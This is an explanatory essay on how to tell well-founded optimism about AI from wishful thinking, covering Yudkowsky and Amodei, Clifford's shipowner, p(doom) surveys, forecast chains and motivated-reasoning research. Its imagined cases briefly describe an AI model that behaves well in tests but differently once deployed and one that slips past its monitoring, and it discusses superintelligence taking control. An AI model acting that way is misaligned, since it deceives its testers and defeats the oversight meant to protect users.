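# Optimism about AI: how to tell mature judgement from wishful thinking

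## What the dispute is about

Optimism about artificial intelligence (AI) is the belief that advanced AI will probably turn out well for humanity. Pessimism about AI is the belief that advanced AI has a large chance of ending in catastrophe. Neither forecast can be checked against the outcome yet, so people on each side argue about how the other side reached its forecast. Pessimists say that optimists believe what they want to believe. Optimists reply that a mature view of the evidence supports hope, and that pessimists have their own motives for despair.

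The feared catastrophe usually involves superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly all intellectual work. The technical worry is about alignment, which means getting an AI system to pursue what its makers or users intend. Misalignment, the failure to do this, can happen because engineers train an AI model rather than writing out its behaviour line by line. They adjust the model until its answers score well on enormous numbers of examples, and habits appear that nobody chose. A person's credence in a claim is the probability she gives it, and p(doom) is the informal name for her credence that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. Someone whose p(doom) is 20% thinks that AI will probably turn out well but also that there is a large chance of catastrophe, so she could be called an optimist or a pessimist.

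### The veteran and the adolescent

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about superintelligence for more than twenty years, made the case against optimists in "AGI Ruin" (2022), a numbered list of reasons to expect that artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI with the full range of human intellectual abilities) will kill everyone. Point 37 describes a life cycle in which a young scientist or founder takes on a problem that is harder than it looks and ignores the older people in the field who tell him so. His theory then turns out to be wrong, the device keeps breaking, and the public shows less interest than he expected. After enough of this, he becomes one of the cynical older people himself.

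Yudkowsky largely accepts this arrangement in ordinary fields, where people survive their failures and learn from them. A new field, though, may have no veterans to give the warning. His example is the proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth summer project, whose organisers thought a carefully chosen group of scientists could make a significant advance in one summer on problems such as getting machines to use language and improve themselves. They were far too hopeful, but their mistake killed no one. With superintelligence, he argues, the first major failure kills everyone, so newcomers never get the chance to learn from it and become veterans. He concludes that people should adopt the veteran's outlook now, because if they can predict that they will come to hold a view, they should already hold it.

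The argument depends heavily on its premise about the first failure. Yudkowsky grants that people with a hundred years and unlimited retries would work out how to align a superintelligence, but he argues that they get only one try once AI reaches a dangerous level. Other researchers expect AI to become dangerous more gradually, with smaller disasters along the way. If they are right, the field will have veterans who have learned from those disasters. The life cycle does give a reason to discount a newcomer's confidence, because newcomers feel confident about tractable and hopeless problems alike. It gives no independent reason to think that alignment is hard, which Yudkowsky has to show by other means.

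Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, also tells a story about growing up, but reaches a more hopeful conclusion. *The Adolescence of Technology* (Amodei, 2026) describes the arrival of powerful AI as a rite of passage for humanity. By powerful AI he means a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, can work alone on a task for days or weeks, and can run as millions of copies. He thinks it is deeply unclear whether humanity's social, political and technological systems are mature enough for such power.

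He rejects "doomerism", by which he means the belief that doom is inevitable, which he calls both false and self-fulfilling, and more broadly a quasi-religious way of thinking about AI risk. He says that in 2023 and 2024 some of the least sensible voices became the loudest. They used the language of religion or science fiction and demanded extreme measures without the evidence to justify them, which he says helped cause a backlash. He is equally critical of policymakers who dismiss the risks, and in a footnote he treats prophecies of salvation the same way as prophecies of doom. If people act decisively and carefully, he says, "our odds are good".

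In support of this, Amodei argues that power-seeking is not an inevitable product of training. He also points to the thousands of researchers now working to understand and steer AI models, to companies that say they will bear commercial costs to keep their models from helping bioterrorists, and to the first laws on AI safety. But a suspicious reader would first pick out his closing claim that humanity tends to find the strength it needs at the last minute, which he supports mainly with his own experience of people's courage.

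Zvi Mowshowitz, who is on the more worried side, replied sharply in *On The Adolescence of Technology*. He objected that the terms "doomerism" and "quasi-religious" lower the standing of Amodei's critics without answering their arguments. He wrote that any plain account of powerful AI will sound like science fiction, and that Amodei himself had opened with a scene from a Carl Sagan film. Mowshowitz then gave his own explanation of the backlash against safety advocates, attributing it mainly to political and economic interests. Both men therefore explain an opposing camp's position partly by something other than its arguments.

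Amodei has since changed his position. In January 2026 he called the idea of stopping or even substantially slowing the technology "fundamentally untenable". By September, he was writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers must improve their models more slowly, though he still thought AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. He also mentions that people accuse Anthropic of doomerism. Evidently some critics can find him too complacent while others find him too gloomy, so the labels are a poor guide to how anyone formed a belief.

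### What makes a belief wishful

The standard example of wishful thinking comes from *The Ethics of Belief* (1877), in which the English mathematician William Clifford imagines a shipowner about to send emigrants to sea. The ship is old, was not very well built, and has often needed repairs. The owner doubts that it is safe, and his doubts make him unhappy because an overhaul would be expensive. He talks himself out of them by reasoning that the ship has survived many voyages and storms, that Providence will surely protect so many families, and that it is ungenerous to suspect the builders. By the time the ship sails, he sincerely believes it is safe, and when it sinks he collects the insurance.

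Clifford holds the shipowner guilty of the deaths, even though he sincerely believed the ship was safe, because he got that belief by stifling his doubts instead of investigating them. Clifford argues that the owner would be just as guilty, though never found out, if the ship had arrived safely and made many more voyages, because what counts about the belief is "not what it was, but how he got it".

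The owner does have some evidence, since the ship has survived those voyages. But they have also worn it out, and he counts them only as evidence for the conclusion that saves him money. Wishful thinking among intelligent people usually seems to work this way, because they rarely believe something without any grounds. A person who says that humanity has come through every previous technology is also citing a fact, and whether she is thinking wishfully depends on what else she has considered.

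Fifty years after Clifford, Sigmund Freud made a similar distinction in *The Future of an Illusion* (1927), a book about religion. He calls a belief an illusion when wish fulfilment is a prominent part of the motive for holding it, whether or not the belief is true. Aristotle's belief that vermin come from dung was an error but not an illusion, because nobody wished it to be true. Columbus's belief that he had found a new sea route to India was an illusion, because he so much wanted to find one. A poor girl who expects a prince to come for her also has an illusion, though it may come true, as Freud says has happened in a few cases.

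Clifford looks at what the believer did with his doubts, and Freud at what the believer wanted. Together they give the sense of wishful thinking that matters for AI, which is believing something, or believing it more strongly, because one wants it to be true. A useful test is to imagine the person without the wish and everything else unchanged. If she would be just as confident, the wish did not affect her belief. If her confidence in a good outcome would drop from 90% to 60%, the wish accounted for the difference, though the remaining 60% may be justified.

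Fear and anger can also lead people to believe things without good evidence, and Clifford gives an example. On an imaginary island, agitators publicly accuse the followers of a minority religion of stealing children. They are sincere, but they could easily have learned from a fair inquiry that the accused were innocent. Clifford condemns them just as he condemns the shipowner, and adds that they would be no better if a later investigation had proved them right. By his standard, someone who predicted an AI catastrophe without ever looking for evidence against it would be equally at fault.

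Clifford's rule that it is always wrong to believe anything on insufficient evidence looks too strict for this subject, because nobody has enough evidence to be certain how superintelligence will turn out. But Clifford also says that people often have a duty to act on probabilities when the evidence does not yet justify belief. Someone with a 70% credence in an outcome claims less than someone who is certain of it, and that credence can be well or badly founded.

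### Why a bad motive does not refute a belief

Even if a critic shows that an optimist's confidence is mostly wishful thinking, it does not follow that AI will turn out badly. Inferring that a belief is false because it has a discreditable origin is one form of the genetic fallacy. Klement (2002), in *When Is Genetic Reasoning Not Fallacious?*, gives the usual reason this is a mistake, which is that whether the cat is on the mat depends on the cat and the mat, not on how someone came to believe it. Similarly, a gun law may be good even if a politician backs it only to win votes.

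Klement thinks that a belief's origin can still count as evidence, and he distinguishes unreliable sources from "anti-reliable" ones, which produce falsehoods much more often than truths. Good eyesight in daylight is reliable, so learning that a belief came from it is a reason to accept the belief. Only an anti-reliable source would count against a belief in the same way. Wishing is hardly ever anti-reliable, only unreliable, since someone who always predicts a good outcome will be right as often as outcomes are good. Showing that a belief came from a wish therefore removes a reason to accept it but gives no reason to think it false.

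For anyone relying on another person's judgement, though, losing that support can be a serious matter. The arithmetic uses the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable a piece of evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. Take a listener who starts with a credence of 50% that AI will turn out well, and who hears an expert say that it will. The figures are invented:

- A careful expert would say so 80% of the time if it were true and 20% of the time if it were false. The ratio is 4, and the listener should move to 80%.
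- An expert whose wishes bend her judgement somewhat would say so 90% of the time if it were true and 60% if it were false. The ratio is 1.5, which justifies a move to 60%.
- An expert who would say so 90% of the time in either case gives a ratio of 1. The listener should stay at 50%.

If a listener starts out thinking AI has a 50% chance of going well, an expert's optimism never gives them reason to drop below 50%. Lowering the estimate because the expert may be a wishful thinker would be the genetic fallacy, which is judging a claim false because of its source. But the same words from three experts can be very different in strength as evidence. A pessimist who would predict disaster whatever the facts is as uninformative as an optimist who would predict success whatever the facts.

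A listener who can follow the expert's argument is in a better position, since she can check it without relying on the expert. In *The Genetic Fallacy* (2008), Yudkowsky gives the example of the chemist Kekulé, who first saw the ring structure of benzene in a dream. Experiments have since settled the structure so well that the dream no longer matters. He thinks people do need to ask where ideas came from when the evidence is less clear, but that technical arguments take priority over psychoanalysing whoever makes them. His own list more or less keeps to this order, mentioning the bright-eyed youngsters only after thirty-six points about the problem itself. Evidence about superintelligence is far less settled than the chemistry of benzene, and most people cannot judge the technical arguments unaided, so it is reasonable for them to ask about motives, provided they do so for both sides.

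### Four cases

How somebody formed a belief and whether it is true are separate questions, so there are four combinations. These are imaginary cases of optimism about AI, on the scale of a single product or career:

| | The belief is true | The belief is false |
|---|---|---|
| **Well formed** | A researcher spends years trying to catch AI models deceiving their testers. She publishes every failure, sees failures become rare even in tests that outsiders design, and concludes that the next model will be safe to release. It is. | Her colleague does the same work with the same care and reaches the same conclusion. The next model behaves well in every test and differently once customers have it. |
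| **Badly formed** | An investor with his savings in AI companies stops reading about accidents and tells himself that engineers always sort these things out. They do. | The head of a company that is behind schedule hears that a model has slipped past its monitoring. He reminds himself that earlier models gave no trouble and releases it, and it does serious harm. |

The company head resembles the shipowner in W. K. Clifford's "The Ethics of Belief", who talks himself into believing that his unsound ship is safe and loses it at sea. The investor resembles the same shipowner in Clifford's second version, where the ship arrives safely. People who judge optimism by results will think the investor is as wise as the researcher and the researcher's unlucky colleague is a fool, and they will be wrong about both. They cannot yet judge optimism about superintelligence this way, because nobody knows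 how it will turn out, but they can already examine the reasoning behind it.

### Three things that maturity could mean

Freud also tells a story of growing up. In Garry Gillard's summary of *The Future of an Illusion*, healthy people leave childish ways behind as reason comes to govern their lives, and healthy societies should do the same as science matures. Gillard points out that the book ends in optimism, even though it is severe about wishes. Perhaps because this picture is attractive, nearly everyone in the AI dispute claims to be the adult, though they don't all mean the same thing by it.

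One meaning of maturity is calibrated belief. A person is calibrated if, for example, about seven in ten of the events they give a 70% chance happen. Yudkowsky's veteran is supposed to be mature in this sense because failure has taught him what to expect. The arrival of superintelligence is a single event, so we can't judge from it alone whether someone's credence of 80% was a good one, but we can use their record on smaller forecasts.

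Maturity can also mean readiness to accept unwelcome news, which the shipowner lacked. What is unwelcome depends on the person. Someone who has spent a career warning of catastrophe may find a run of reassuring results harder to accept than another alarming one. Amodei recognises this when he says that an honest search for evidence of danger must also be able to find evidence that the danger is absent.

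When Amodei asks whether humanity is mature enough for powerful AI, however, he is mostly asking about responsible action, by companies and governments as much as by individuals. How responsibly people act doesn't depend only on what they believe. Clifford considers a shipowner who says he is certain his ship is safe but will have it examined anyway, because other people's lives are at stake. Clifford approves but doubts this helps much, since someone who already holds a strong belief, or wants to, cannot investigate as fairly as someone who is really in doubt. Perhaps the shipowner could hire someone else to investigate. A forecaster may also be well calibrated and still do nothing about what she predicts.

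A moderate tone is not evidence of any of these. Mowshowitz suspects Amodei of trying to look like the sensible moderate, and Amodei thinks shrill voices did harm. Even if both are right, that would not show whether the calm speaker or the shrill one had examined the evidence more carefully.

### The order of the checks

To judge whether an optimist is thinking maturely or wishfully, it makes sense to start with exactly what she claims, because a vague hope can never turn out wrong. The next step is to understand how wishes and fears distort beliefs in general. Her reasons should come before her interests and group loyalties, because technical arguments take priority. The last steps are to look at how earlier forecasts by optimists and pessimists turned out, and at how her confidence changes with new evidence.

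The remaining checks concern hope instead of belief. To hope for an outcome is to want it, think it possible but not certain, and let that desire guide one's attention and actions. Philosophers disagree about what else hope involves, but it doesn't require a high probability, so a person with a large p(doom) can still hope. One check is whether hope helps bring about the good outcome. Amodei implies that it does when he calls belief in inevitable doom self-fulfilling. The last check concerns what a person who hopes well does. Pessimists should face all these checks on the same terms.

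## Turning a hopeful statement into a claim that can be wrong

Someone who says "I am optimistic about AI" has not said anything that events could contradict. Suppose that over the next twenty years AI helps doctors cure several cancers and puts millions of people out of work. She and a friend who called himself a pessimist could both say they were right. To make a forecast, she has to name an outcome, a probability, a date, and the conditions the forecast depends on. For example, she might give an 85% chance that AI will not have killed a tenth of humanity by the end of 2050, provided no war or treaty stops its development first.

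If an optimist doesn't specify the outcome, she can count any benefit as a success. If she says "probably" without giving a number, she could mean anything from 51% to 99%. Without a date, she can always say that the outcome is still coming, and without stated conditions, she can excuse a failure by claiming afterwards that she had assumed something that turned out to be false.

Pessimists are often just as vague. In *Will AI Kill You?*, the journalist Singal writes that he is "pretty worried" but has trouble being more specific, which is an honest report of his mood. In *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026), Chivers reports that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano sees "meaningful risk" of a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". Christiano names an outcome, but "meaningful" could mean 2% or 40%, and "the very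 near term" could mean one year or five.

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, objects to extinction warnings on the grounds that scientific claims must be falsifiable to differ from religious arguments (Scripps News, *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*). The same objection applies to promises of abundance.

Adding a number and a date to a claim helps, though less than one might expect. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction from AI within the next decade at more than 10%, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). Suppose he meant about 10%. People can check the forecast only if humanity survives, which he thought was the most likely outcome anyway. Hubinger would have given survival a 90% chance and someone who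 saw no risk would have given it 100%, so the likelihood ratio between their views is only 1.1. Survival would be much stronger evidence against someone who had put 95% on extinction by 2036, with a ratio of 20.

Forecasters therefore also need smaller and nearer events to predict. In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and superforecasters (people with excellent records in forecasting contests) how likely AI was to cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage before the end of 2050. The median expert said 62% and the median superforecaster said 70%, according to *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. People will be able to settle that question, but an optimist about humanity's survival could accept both figures without changing her mind, since a cyberattack that did $100 billion in damage would count.

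### Moods, rallying calls and conditionals

People often talk about AI's future without making a forecast, and sometimes they are expressing a temperament. A cheerful person expects most things to work out. If someone asks her for a probability, she may find that she has never thought of one, or that hers is lower than her tone suggested.

Other statements are meant to rally people. A coach who tells a losing team at half-time that it will win is trying to make the players run harder, and nobody holds him to the prediction. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) says that "nothing about the future of AI is inevitable". That is a good reason to act, but it rules out only probabilities of 0% and 100%. Jacob Coxon, the researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, wrote that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by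 the end of the decade". He was trying to raise an alarm, and "could" is compatible with a chance of one in a thousand.

The most common form of optimism about AI is conditional, holding that AI will go well if we act well. Amodei, for example, claims that humanity's odds are good if people act decisively and carefully. In an open letter, more than 1,250 AI researchers promise a "dramatically better future" but add that it "is not guaranteed", according to Information Age's *'Superhuman' AI agents are actively stealing your data*. Pessimists make conditional claims too. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares titled their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* specifies the condition as AI laboratories building superhuman AI with present methods.

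To get from a conditional to a forecast one needs the probability of the condition:

P(good) = P(we act well) × P(good if we do) + P(we act badly) × P(good if we do not)

Suppose two people agree that the chance of a good outcome is 90% if companies and governments act carefully and 40% if they do not. One thinks careful action is 80% likely, so her forecast is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.4, or 80%. The other thinks it is 20% likely, so his forecast is 50%. Both can sincerely say that AI will go well if we act well, but only she is an optimist. Similarly, someone could think that superintelligence, if built, would be 95% likely to kill everyone, and yet think it 90% likely that governments will prevent anyone from building it. If that person saw no other danger from AI, their p(doom) would be 9.5%.

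An optimist who predicts that AI will go well if people act carefully can also excuse her prediction after a catastrophe by saying that people evidently did not act carefully enough. She can prevent this by saying beforehand what would count as careful action, for instance that from 2028 outside inspectors test every leading model before its release.

NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* reports a more exact conditional forecast from the MIT AI Risk Initiative. More than 270 experts gave a 10% chance that AI would cause over a million deaths or over $100 billion in losses within five years if nobody introduces further safeguards. This forecast has all four parts, but if governments do add safeguards, later events can't show whether it was right.

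### The same number under different labels

Few people in the dispute have stated a probability in full. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists p(doom) figures for well-known people without dates or original wording, and warns that the definition of doom varies between estimates. In late 2026 the non-profit Palisade Research released interviews with twelve current and former employees of leading AI companies. One of them, Geoffrey Irving, compared the odds of human extinction to a coin toss, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*.

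| Person | Probability | Of what, and by when | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei | 10–25% | "Doom", with no definition or deadline | In a 2025 list | *The AI Risk Spectrum* |
| Geoffrey Hinton | 10% "doesn't seem an unreasonable estimate" | AI killing all humans within a decade | September 2026 | International Business Times |
| Evan Hubinger | More than 10% | Human extinction from AI within the next decade | September 2026 | Los Angeles Times |
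| Geoffrey Irving | About 50% | Human extinction, no deadline | 2026 | SMARTmania |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | Above 95% | "Doom", with no definition or deadline | In a 2025 list | *The AI Risk Spectrum* |
| Yann LeCun | Below 0.01% | "Doom", with no definition or deadline | In a 2025 list | *The AI Risk Spectrum* |

The labels fit Yudkowsky and LeCun, an AI scientist who has long dismissed the danger, but they fit the others badly. Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on AI, left Google so that he could speak more freely about its dangers. Yet the same 2025 list puts his estimate at 10–20%, entirely within the range of the more hopeful Amodei. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind told Palisade that the chance of extinction was at least 10% and that he found this absurdly high. Someone else could be relieved by the same figure, since it means a chance of survival of up to 90%.

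Equal numbers can also hide a disagreement, because Hubinger's figure covers ten years and Amodei's has no deadline. If the risk were 10% in every decade, the total would reach 41% after five decades (1 − 0.9⁵). Most people who fear superintelligence expect the danger to be concentrated in the years around its arrival, so 41% probably overstates what Hubinger believes, though his wording leaves this unclear. Deadlines can also change in reporting. A summary above the Los Angeles Times article changed "within the next decade" to "this decade", which brings the deadline forward by about six years.

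Hinton told the BBC that "nobody knows how to estimate it" before he called 10% not unreasonable. According to the magazine Prospect, he was responding to Hubinger's figure, so the two figures are not independent estimates. The number may also have spread to language models. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports the answers of 241 language models from 33 developers to a standard survey question about extinction. The answers came out at about 10%, and the researchers think the models were probably repeating published polls of experts, which people read too.

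### What the surveys asked

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents the fourth survey, which was conducted in December 2024 and published in September 2026. The details here come from *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), on the Hungarian business site Portfolio. AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at six leading venues, and about 10% replied. It asked them how likely advances in AI were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 10% and the mean was 18.3%. The mean is higher because a minority gave large numbers, and about a quarter of respondents answered 25% or more.

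The median rose from 5% in 2023 to 10% in the latest survey, but researchers' fear may not have doubled. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers, so a small shift in answers can move the median from 5% to 10%. In the latest survey, 51% of respondents gave at least 10%. According to AI Impacts, between a third and a half already did in 2023, depending on the question.

The question has no deadline and no condition, so each respondent has to guess how well humanity will respond. It combines extinction with a permanent loss of power that people might survive. It also leaves out how good the future would be if neither happened. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, because those companies now publish less at the venues AI Impacts sampled.

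Small changes of wording can shift a forecast by decades. The same researchers gave 2042 as the year by which there was a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. When asked instead when every occupation could be automated, they gave 2098. AI Impacts does not know why the gap is so large. Since two similar questions about timing produced answers 56 years apart, it would be odd to trust the extinction figure to within a few points.

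The choice of respondents also affects the result. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that before an event at Harvard University, attendees gave a mean of 50.5% on a question adapted from AI Impacts. Researchers had given 16.2% in 2023. The attendees had chosen to come to an event on the subject, and the organisers had added the word "unimpeded" to the question, which may have led people to imagine that nobody would intervene.

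Researchers look far more hopeful in surveys about AI's overall effect. In 2025, the Pew Research Center found that 56% of AI experts, but only 17% of American adults, expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next twenty years, as Portfolio reports. An expert with a p(doom) of 15% could easily be among the 56%, because the question is about the likely overall effect, not the worst case. In the 2023 survey by AI Impacts, 68% of researchers thought good outcomes from human-level AI were more likely than bad ones, and nearly half of these gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance. In a much smaller survey of 103 AI researchers by the news site Cybernews in October 2026, 48.5% expected a good long-term effect on humanity and 9.7% expected an extremely negative one, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*.

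Pollsters usually ask people to choose between words, not percentages. In October 2025 YouGov asked 1,770 American adults how likely AI was to destroy humanity, and 53% said somewhat or very likely, according to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026). One respondent may take "somewhat likely" to mean 10% and another 60%, and the reported question set no date. Public First used stronger wording in six Western countries in September 2026, and on average 12% agreed that AI will almost certainly destroy humanity, as IRTAFAX reported in *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати*. Between 55% and 65% in each country saw at least a moderate risk. The same poll could therefore be reported as showing that most people fear extinction or that hardly anyone expects it.

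Portfolio cites a survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3% gave existential risk as their main concern when they could name any concern they liked. This is consistent with the 10% median, because a person may think a disaster has a one in ten chance and still worry more about deepfakes, which are already here.

### Building the forecast from steps

A forecaster who wants something better than a number off the top of her head can break the outcome into steps and multiply their probabilities. The figures here are invented. She might say that a catastrophe requires three things:

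- People build superintelligence this century: 0.8.
- If they do, it pursues goals that nobody intended: 0.3.
- If it does, it permanently takes control from humanity: 0.3.

The product is 0.072, so the risk is 7.2%. A more hopeful friend agrees about the first step but puts each of the others at 0.1, and gets 0.8%. Neither 0.3 nor 0.1 sounds extreme, but the two results differ by a factor of nine.

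Now suppose she starts by listing what success requires. She thinks five things must happen for AI to turn out well: engineers find a way to align superintelligence, every leading company uses it, nobody steals the systems, no small group uses them to seize power, and the safeguards keep working as new models replace old ones. She feels quite confident about each step and gives it a probability of 0.9. But 0.9⁵ is 0.59, which leaves a 41% chance that something goes wrong. That is nearly six times her original estimate of 7.2%, though she has learned nothing new.

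The probability of almost any such chain falls as it gets longer, because few people will give a step 100%. If ten steps each have a 90% chance, the chance that all of them happen is 35%. So a hopeful person can get a comforting answer by listing everything that would have to happen for AI to kill us, and a fearful person can get a frightening one by listing everything that would have to go right. Either can do this without meaning to. Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University, made catastrophe look improbable when he told Scripps News that an AI-designed virus would probably fail because assembling it takes many steps and one error ruins it. Jason Wolfe, a researcher at OpenAI, made success look improbable when he wrote that humanity will be lucky to stay on a "narrow path between all the bad outcomes", as quoted in Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar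 Bill for AI Pause*.

A risk chain also covers only one route to disaster. Hinton told the BBC that there were "countless other ways" in which AI could get rid of us, and if he is right, the total risk could be large even if the probability of one route is small. A success chain can overstate the risk, because it treats each failure as final when people might have time to repair it. The steps may also depend on one another. If engineers find a reliable way to align superintelligence, companies will probably be more willing to use it, so the later steps should have probabilities above 0.9. Raising those four to 0.98 increases the chance of success from 59% to 83%.

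She can check her estimates by building both chains for the same outcome and date. If "success" means avoiding catastrophe, the two results should add up to 100%. Hers are a 7.2% risk of catastrophe and a 59% chance of success, so she has to account for the missing third. Her risk chain leaves out catastrophes in which people use AI to seize power or to start a pandemic. If each of these routes is as likely as the first, and all three are independent, the total risk is 1 − 0.928³, or 20%. She then decides that people would repair about half of the failures in her success chain before they became catastrophic, which raises each step to 0.95 and the chance of success to 77%. The two results now add up to 97%, and the remaining gap is smaller than her doubt about any single step.

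She needs a reason for each of these changes, because she could also have made the sums agree by adjusting whichever numbers she liked least. Her friend can do the same exercise and arrive at a consistent risk of 3%, but they can then see which steps they disagree about and look for evidence on those.

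## Knowing how wishes bend beliefs

The forecaster who built two chains had to make a judgement at nearly every step, and a wish could have affected any of those judgements without her noticing. Psychologists have studied how this happens since the 1930s. They have good evidence that motives affect how people reason, but much weaker evidence that wanting an event makes people expect it. They still disagree about whether most people are optimistic.

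### Building a case

People usually can't believe something just because they want to. Kunda (1990) argues in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* that a person who wants to reach a conclusion tries to justify it well enough to convince a neutral observer, and if she can't, she has to accept the unwelcome alternative. But her wish affects which facts and rules come to mind while she looks for a justification. A student who wants to succeed at university may remember more of her past successes than failures, and may come up with a theory about why her personality suits academic work. She feels objective because she has reasons, and she doesn't realise that with a different wish she might have found reasons for the opposite view.

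Suppose a woman knows ten independent facts about AI. Five favour a good outcome and five a bad one, each with a likelihood ratio of 2 in its own direction. If she starts at 50% and considers all ten, they cancel out and she stays at 50%. If she recalls only four of the hopeful facts and one of the worrying ones, the odds of a good outcome become 8 to 1 (2⁴ ÷ 2), or 89%. A more fearful friend who recalls four worrying facts and one hopeful one reaches 11%.

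Both of them applied Bayes's rule correctly, multiplying their odds by the likelihood ratio of each new piece of evidence. Their mistake was to treat the facts they had in mind as a fair sample of everything they knew. So a person can update correctly on the facts they have in mind and still be thinking wishfully. A critic who checks only the arithmetic will miss this mistake, and needs to ask what the person left out.

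People also doubt unwelcome evidence more than welcome evidence. *The Influence of Outcome Desirability on Optimism* (Krizan and Windschitl, 2007) mentions experiments in which people thought a test more valid if they had done well on it, and found a research claim less convincing if it meant bad news for them. An optimist does the same if she looks for flaws in every alarming experiment but accepts a reassuring one after reading only its summary, and so does a pessimist who treats each reassuring result as a fluke.

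A wish can also affect when someone stops looking for evidence. Kruglanski and his colleagues, whose work Kunda discusses, think that people with different motives may go through much the same reasoning but "freeze" it at different points. Suppose someone reads reports about AI in random order, and hopeful and worrying reports are equally common. If she always reads nine, most will be hopeful half the time. If she stops as soon as the hopeful ones are ahead, and otherwise reads all nine, she will finish with a hopeful majority about 75% of the time, often after reading only one report. A lead of one is weak evidence and should change her view only a little, but she may later remember only that most of what she read was encouraging.

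Giving people a reason to be accurate can improve their judgement. In experiments that Kunda reviews, people who expected to justify their judgements to others relied less on first impressions. The psychologist Philip Tetlock found this effect only when he told participants before they saw the evidence, presumably because those told afterwards had already taken it in carelessly. But the participants in these experiments had no reason to prefer one answer to another. The results therefore don't show that a person who badly wants AI to go well, or has staked her reputation on its going badly, would reason more fairly if she knew she would have to defend her forecast.

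### Wanting and expecting

Before the American presidential election of 1932, 93% of Franklin Roosevelt's supporters expected him to win, while 73% of Herbert Hoover's supporters expected Hoover to win. Researchers have since found the same pattern in many other elections and among sports fans. Krizan and Windschitl point out that wishful thinking is only one possible explanation. What voters know about a candidate may affect both how much they like him and how well they expect him to do. Some people may also come to support a candidate because they expect him to win.

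Similar explanations could apply to AI. A doctor who has seen an AI system catch tumours that she missed may, because of that experience, both like the technology and expect good things from it. Someone who has concluded on other grounds that AI will go well may then become fond of it. We can't tell which of these happened from a survey showing that enthusiasts are optimistic.

To find out whether wishes cause expectations, researchers need to change what people want and see whether their expectations change too. Krizan and Windschitl reviewed experiments that did this for outcomes the participants could not influence, such as which card someone would draw from a deck. They found mixed results and called the evidence that desires influence expectations "surprisingly thin". They also stressed that overconfidence in a good outcome does not establish wishful thinking, since people can underestimate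 their risk of a disease because they don't know what causes it.

They suggest that wishes may distort forecasts less than other judgements. Someone who predicts a card knows she will soon find out whether she was right, so she has a motive to be accurate and may also want to avoid disappointment. Someone who judges her own character, or the strength of an argument, can expect no such test. If this is right, wishes should distort forecasts about superintelligence more than forecasts about cards, because most forecasters will not learn the answer for years. If humanity does not survive, no one will be alive to see that the optimists were wrong. Pessimists who give distant dates are nearly as safe from being proved wrong.

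Krizan and Windschitl (2009) report in *Wishful Thinking about the Future* that people's wishes affect their yes-or-no predictions differently from their judgements of likelihood. A person's answer to "will AI go well?" may therefore not match her answer to "how likely is AI to go well?", so it is worth asking both.

### Football fans and other people's goals

The results may also have been weak because the participants hardly cared what happened. In *Hope Over Experience*, Massey, Simmons and Armor (2011) doubted that a $5 prize could make people want an outcome the way they do in important decisions, so they studied fans of American football instead. Before each week of the 17-week 2008 season, they asked fans of all 32 National Football League teams to predict the winner and margin of every game. Participants could earn up to $3.50 a week, minus 25 cents for each point of average error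 in their predictions, and a website displayed everyone's earnings. The main results come from the 386 people who completed at least 14 weekly surveys.

These fans predicted that their favourite team would win 69% of the time, although their teams won only about half their games. They were too optimistic in every week of the season, and by about as much after four months as after four weeks. They did get better at distinguishing the games their team would win from the ones it would lose, but they still predicted too many wins. Massey and colleagues compare this to a weather forecaster who can tell warm days from cold ones but whose forecasts are on average ten degrees too high.

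Fans might predict wins for their favourite team partly because they support good teams or know more about their own. The researchers adjusted for the bookmakers' forecasts, each team's strength and how familiar fans were with it. Fans were still about 16 percentage points more likely to predict a win for a team if it was their favourite, compared with 19 points before the adjustment. The researchers also asked half of the fans each week how much they wanted their team to win, and those who wanted it more were more likely to have predicted it. But the fans answered after making their predictions, and a confident prediction may have made them want the win more, so this result is less convincing than it seems.

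Massey and colleagues did not assign people to teams at random, so their evidence is weaker than an experiment's. But the people they studied had strong wishes, made real forecasts and got prompt feedback, which didn't eliminate their optimism. People who care about AI are probably no less susceptible, since they get hardly any feedback on their long-range forecasts.

People may also be too optimistic about goals that belong to someone else. In *Crowds Believe in You*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) studied Manifold, a website where people bet play money on the answers to questions. The price in each market can be read as the crowd's estimate of the probability that the answer is yes. They looked at 6,150 markets in which 1,660 people asked about their own futures, for example whether they would go to the gym three times that week. Final prices implied that the answer would be yes 49.4% of the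 time, but it was yes only 45.0% of the time. In markets about outside events such as elections, created by people who had never opened a market about themselves, the gap was 0.9 points.

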